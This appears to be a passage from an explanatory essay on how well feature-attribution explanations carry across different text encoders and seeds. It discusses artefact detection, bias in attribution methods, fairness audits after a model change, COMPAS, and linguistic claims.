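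The two studies are compatible if images contain redundant evidence. For text, they suggest that an analyst could more easily support the claim that BERT's top words are enough for other encoders to classify the sentiment than the claim that these are the most important words. A study could test the first claim by passing only BERT's top 10% of words to RoBERTa, then repeating this with RoBERTa's own top 10% and with a random 10%.

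### Finding artefacts in a dataset

How much the third premise matters depends on the use. Someone looking for artefacts, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup data, doesn't need it. If one accurate model relies on "Posting", the dataset allows this, which is reason enough to clean it. Disagreement between models is useful here because each may exploit a different artefact, so finding no suspicious words with one model doesn't show that the data are clean. The searcher should collect suspicious words from several seeds and encoders, including words on which the models disagree.

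This use does need the second premise, and Clark and colleagues give reason to doubt it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, to half of each, or to none. The first group of networks relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate the classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in every group, including the networks trained without it. Whether a test image had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in the watermark area's importance, while the watermark's relation to the class during training explained at most 3%.

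The explanations for all these networks would mark the watermark as important, although only some of the networks had learned to use it as a clue to the species. Explanations can therefore agree across models because the method is biased. Text has no exact equivalent of a bright watermark, but *Explanation Bias is a Product* reports preferences for certain positions and words, which raise a similar concern. The remedy is to test a high-ranking artefact by removing it from the texts, or adding it to the other class, and seeing whether the predictions change.

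### Auditing a model after replacing its encoder

Suppose a company audits a BERT classifier that assigns professions to biographies, finds that words such as "she" and "he" have little influence, and later switches to RoBERTa with the same accuracy. The audit doesn't cover the new model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* concludes from its tabular results that "model selection is an explanation choice", and because of the variation between seeds, even a retrained BERT needs a new audit. Knowledge about the data does carry over. If gendered words predict profession in the training set, every model trained on it could learn to use them.

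An audit has to be true to the model, which favours interventional values, but these can miss indirect effects. In the census experiment, Laberge and colleagues examined a woman with a low predicted income and found that no forest in their set gave her gender much weight. They suggest that a company could use this in court. But the forests could also use a field recording whether someone is a husband or a wife, and interventional values would credit any effect of gender through that field to the field itself. Conditional values can reveal such a proxy, as they did for body mass index, but they may also give credit to a word the model ignores. An auditor could instead rewrite each biography with the other gender throughout, including names and words such as "husband", and compare the old and new classifiers' predictions.

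Fisher and colleagues' approach is useful when the auditor has no access to the model. They studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, by finding the range of reliance on race and sex among models that predict its scores well. They concluded that these features and their proxies are probably not the dominant factors in its scores. Their approach doesn't require any one model to match COMPAS, as explaining a single surrogate model would, but it assumes that some model in the set relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

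### Scientific claims about language

A claim that certain words distinguish opinion writing from news, or praise from criticism, needs all three premises to hold beyond one dataset. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the same difficulty in genetics, where researchers want to know which genes carry unique information about a trait but usually measure importance in a single model.

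A linguist could start with words that rank highly across several seeds, encoders and attribution methods, and group those that can stand in for one another. They could then check the groups on texts from another source without using the original models. The Louvain group similarly used recurring words from ten models as features in a logistic regression, which improved the regression's accuracy on a different newspaper. That result supports a claim about the features as a set, but not about the rank of any one word.

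Averaging across models cannot separate the effects of two words that always occur together in the data. If "superb" and "moving" were such a pair, a researcher who wanted to know which conveys more praise would have to find or write reviews that contain only one of the two words and ask people to judge those reviews.
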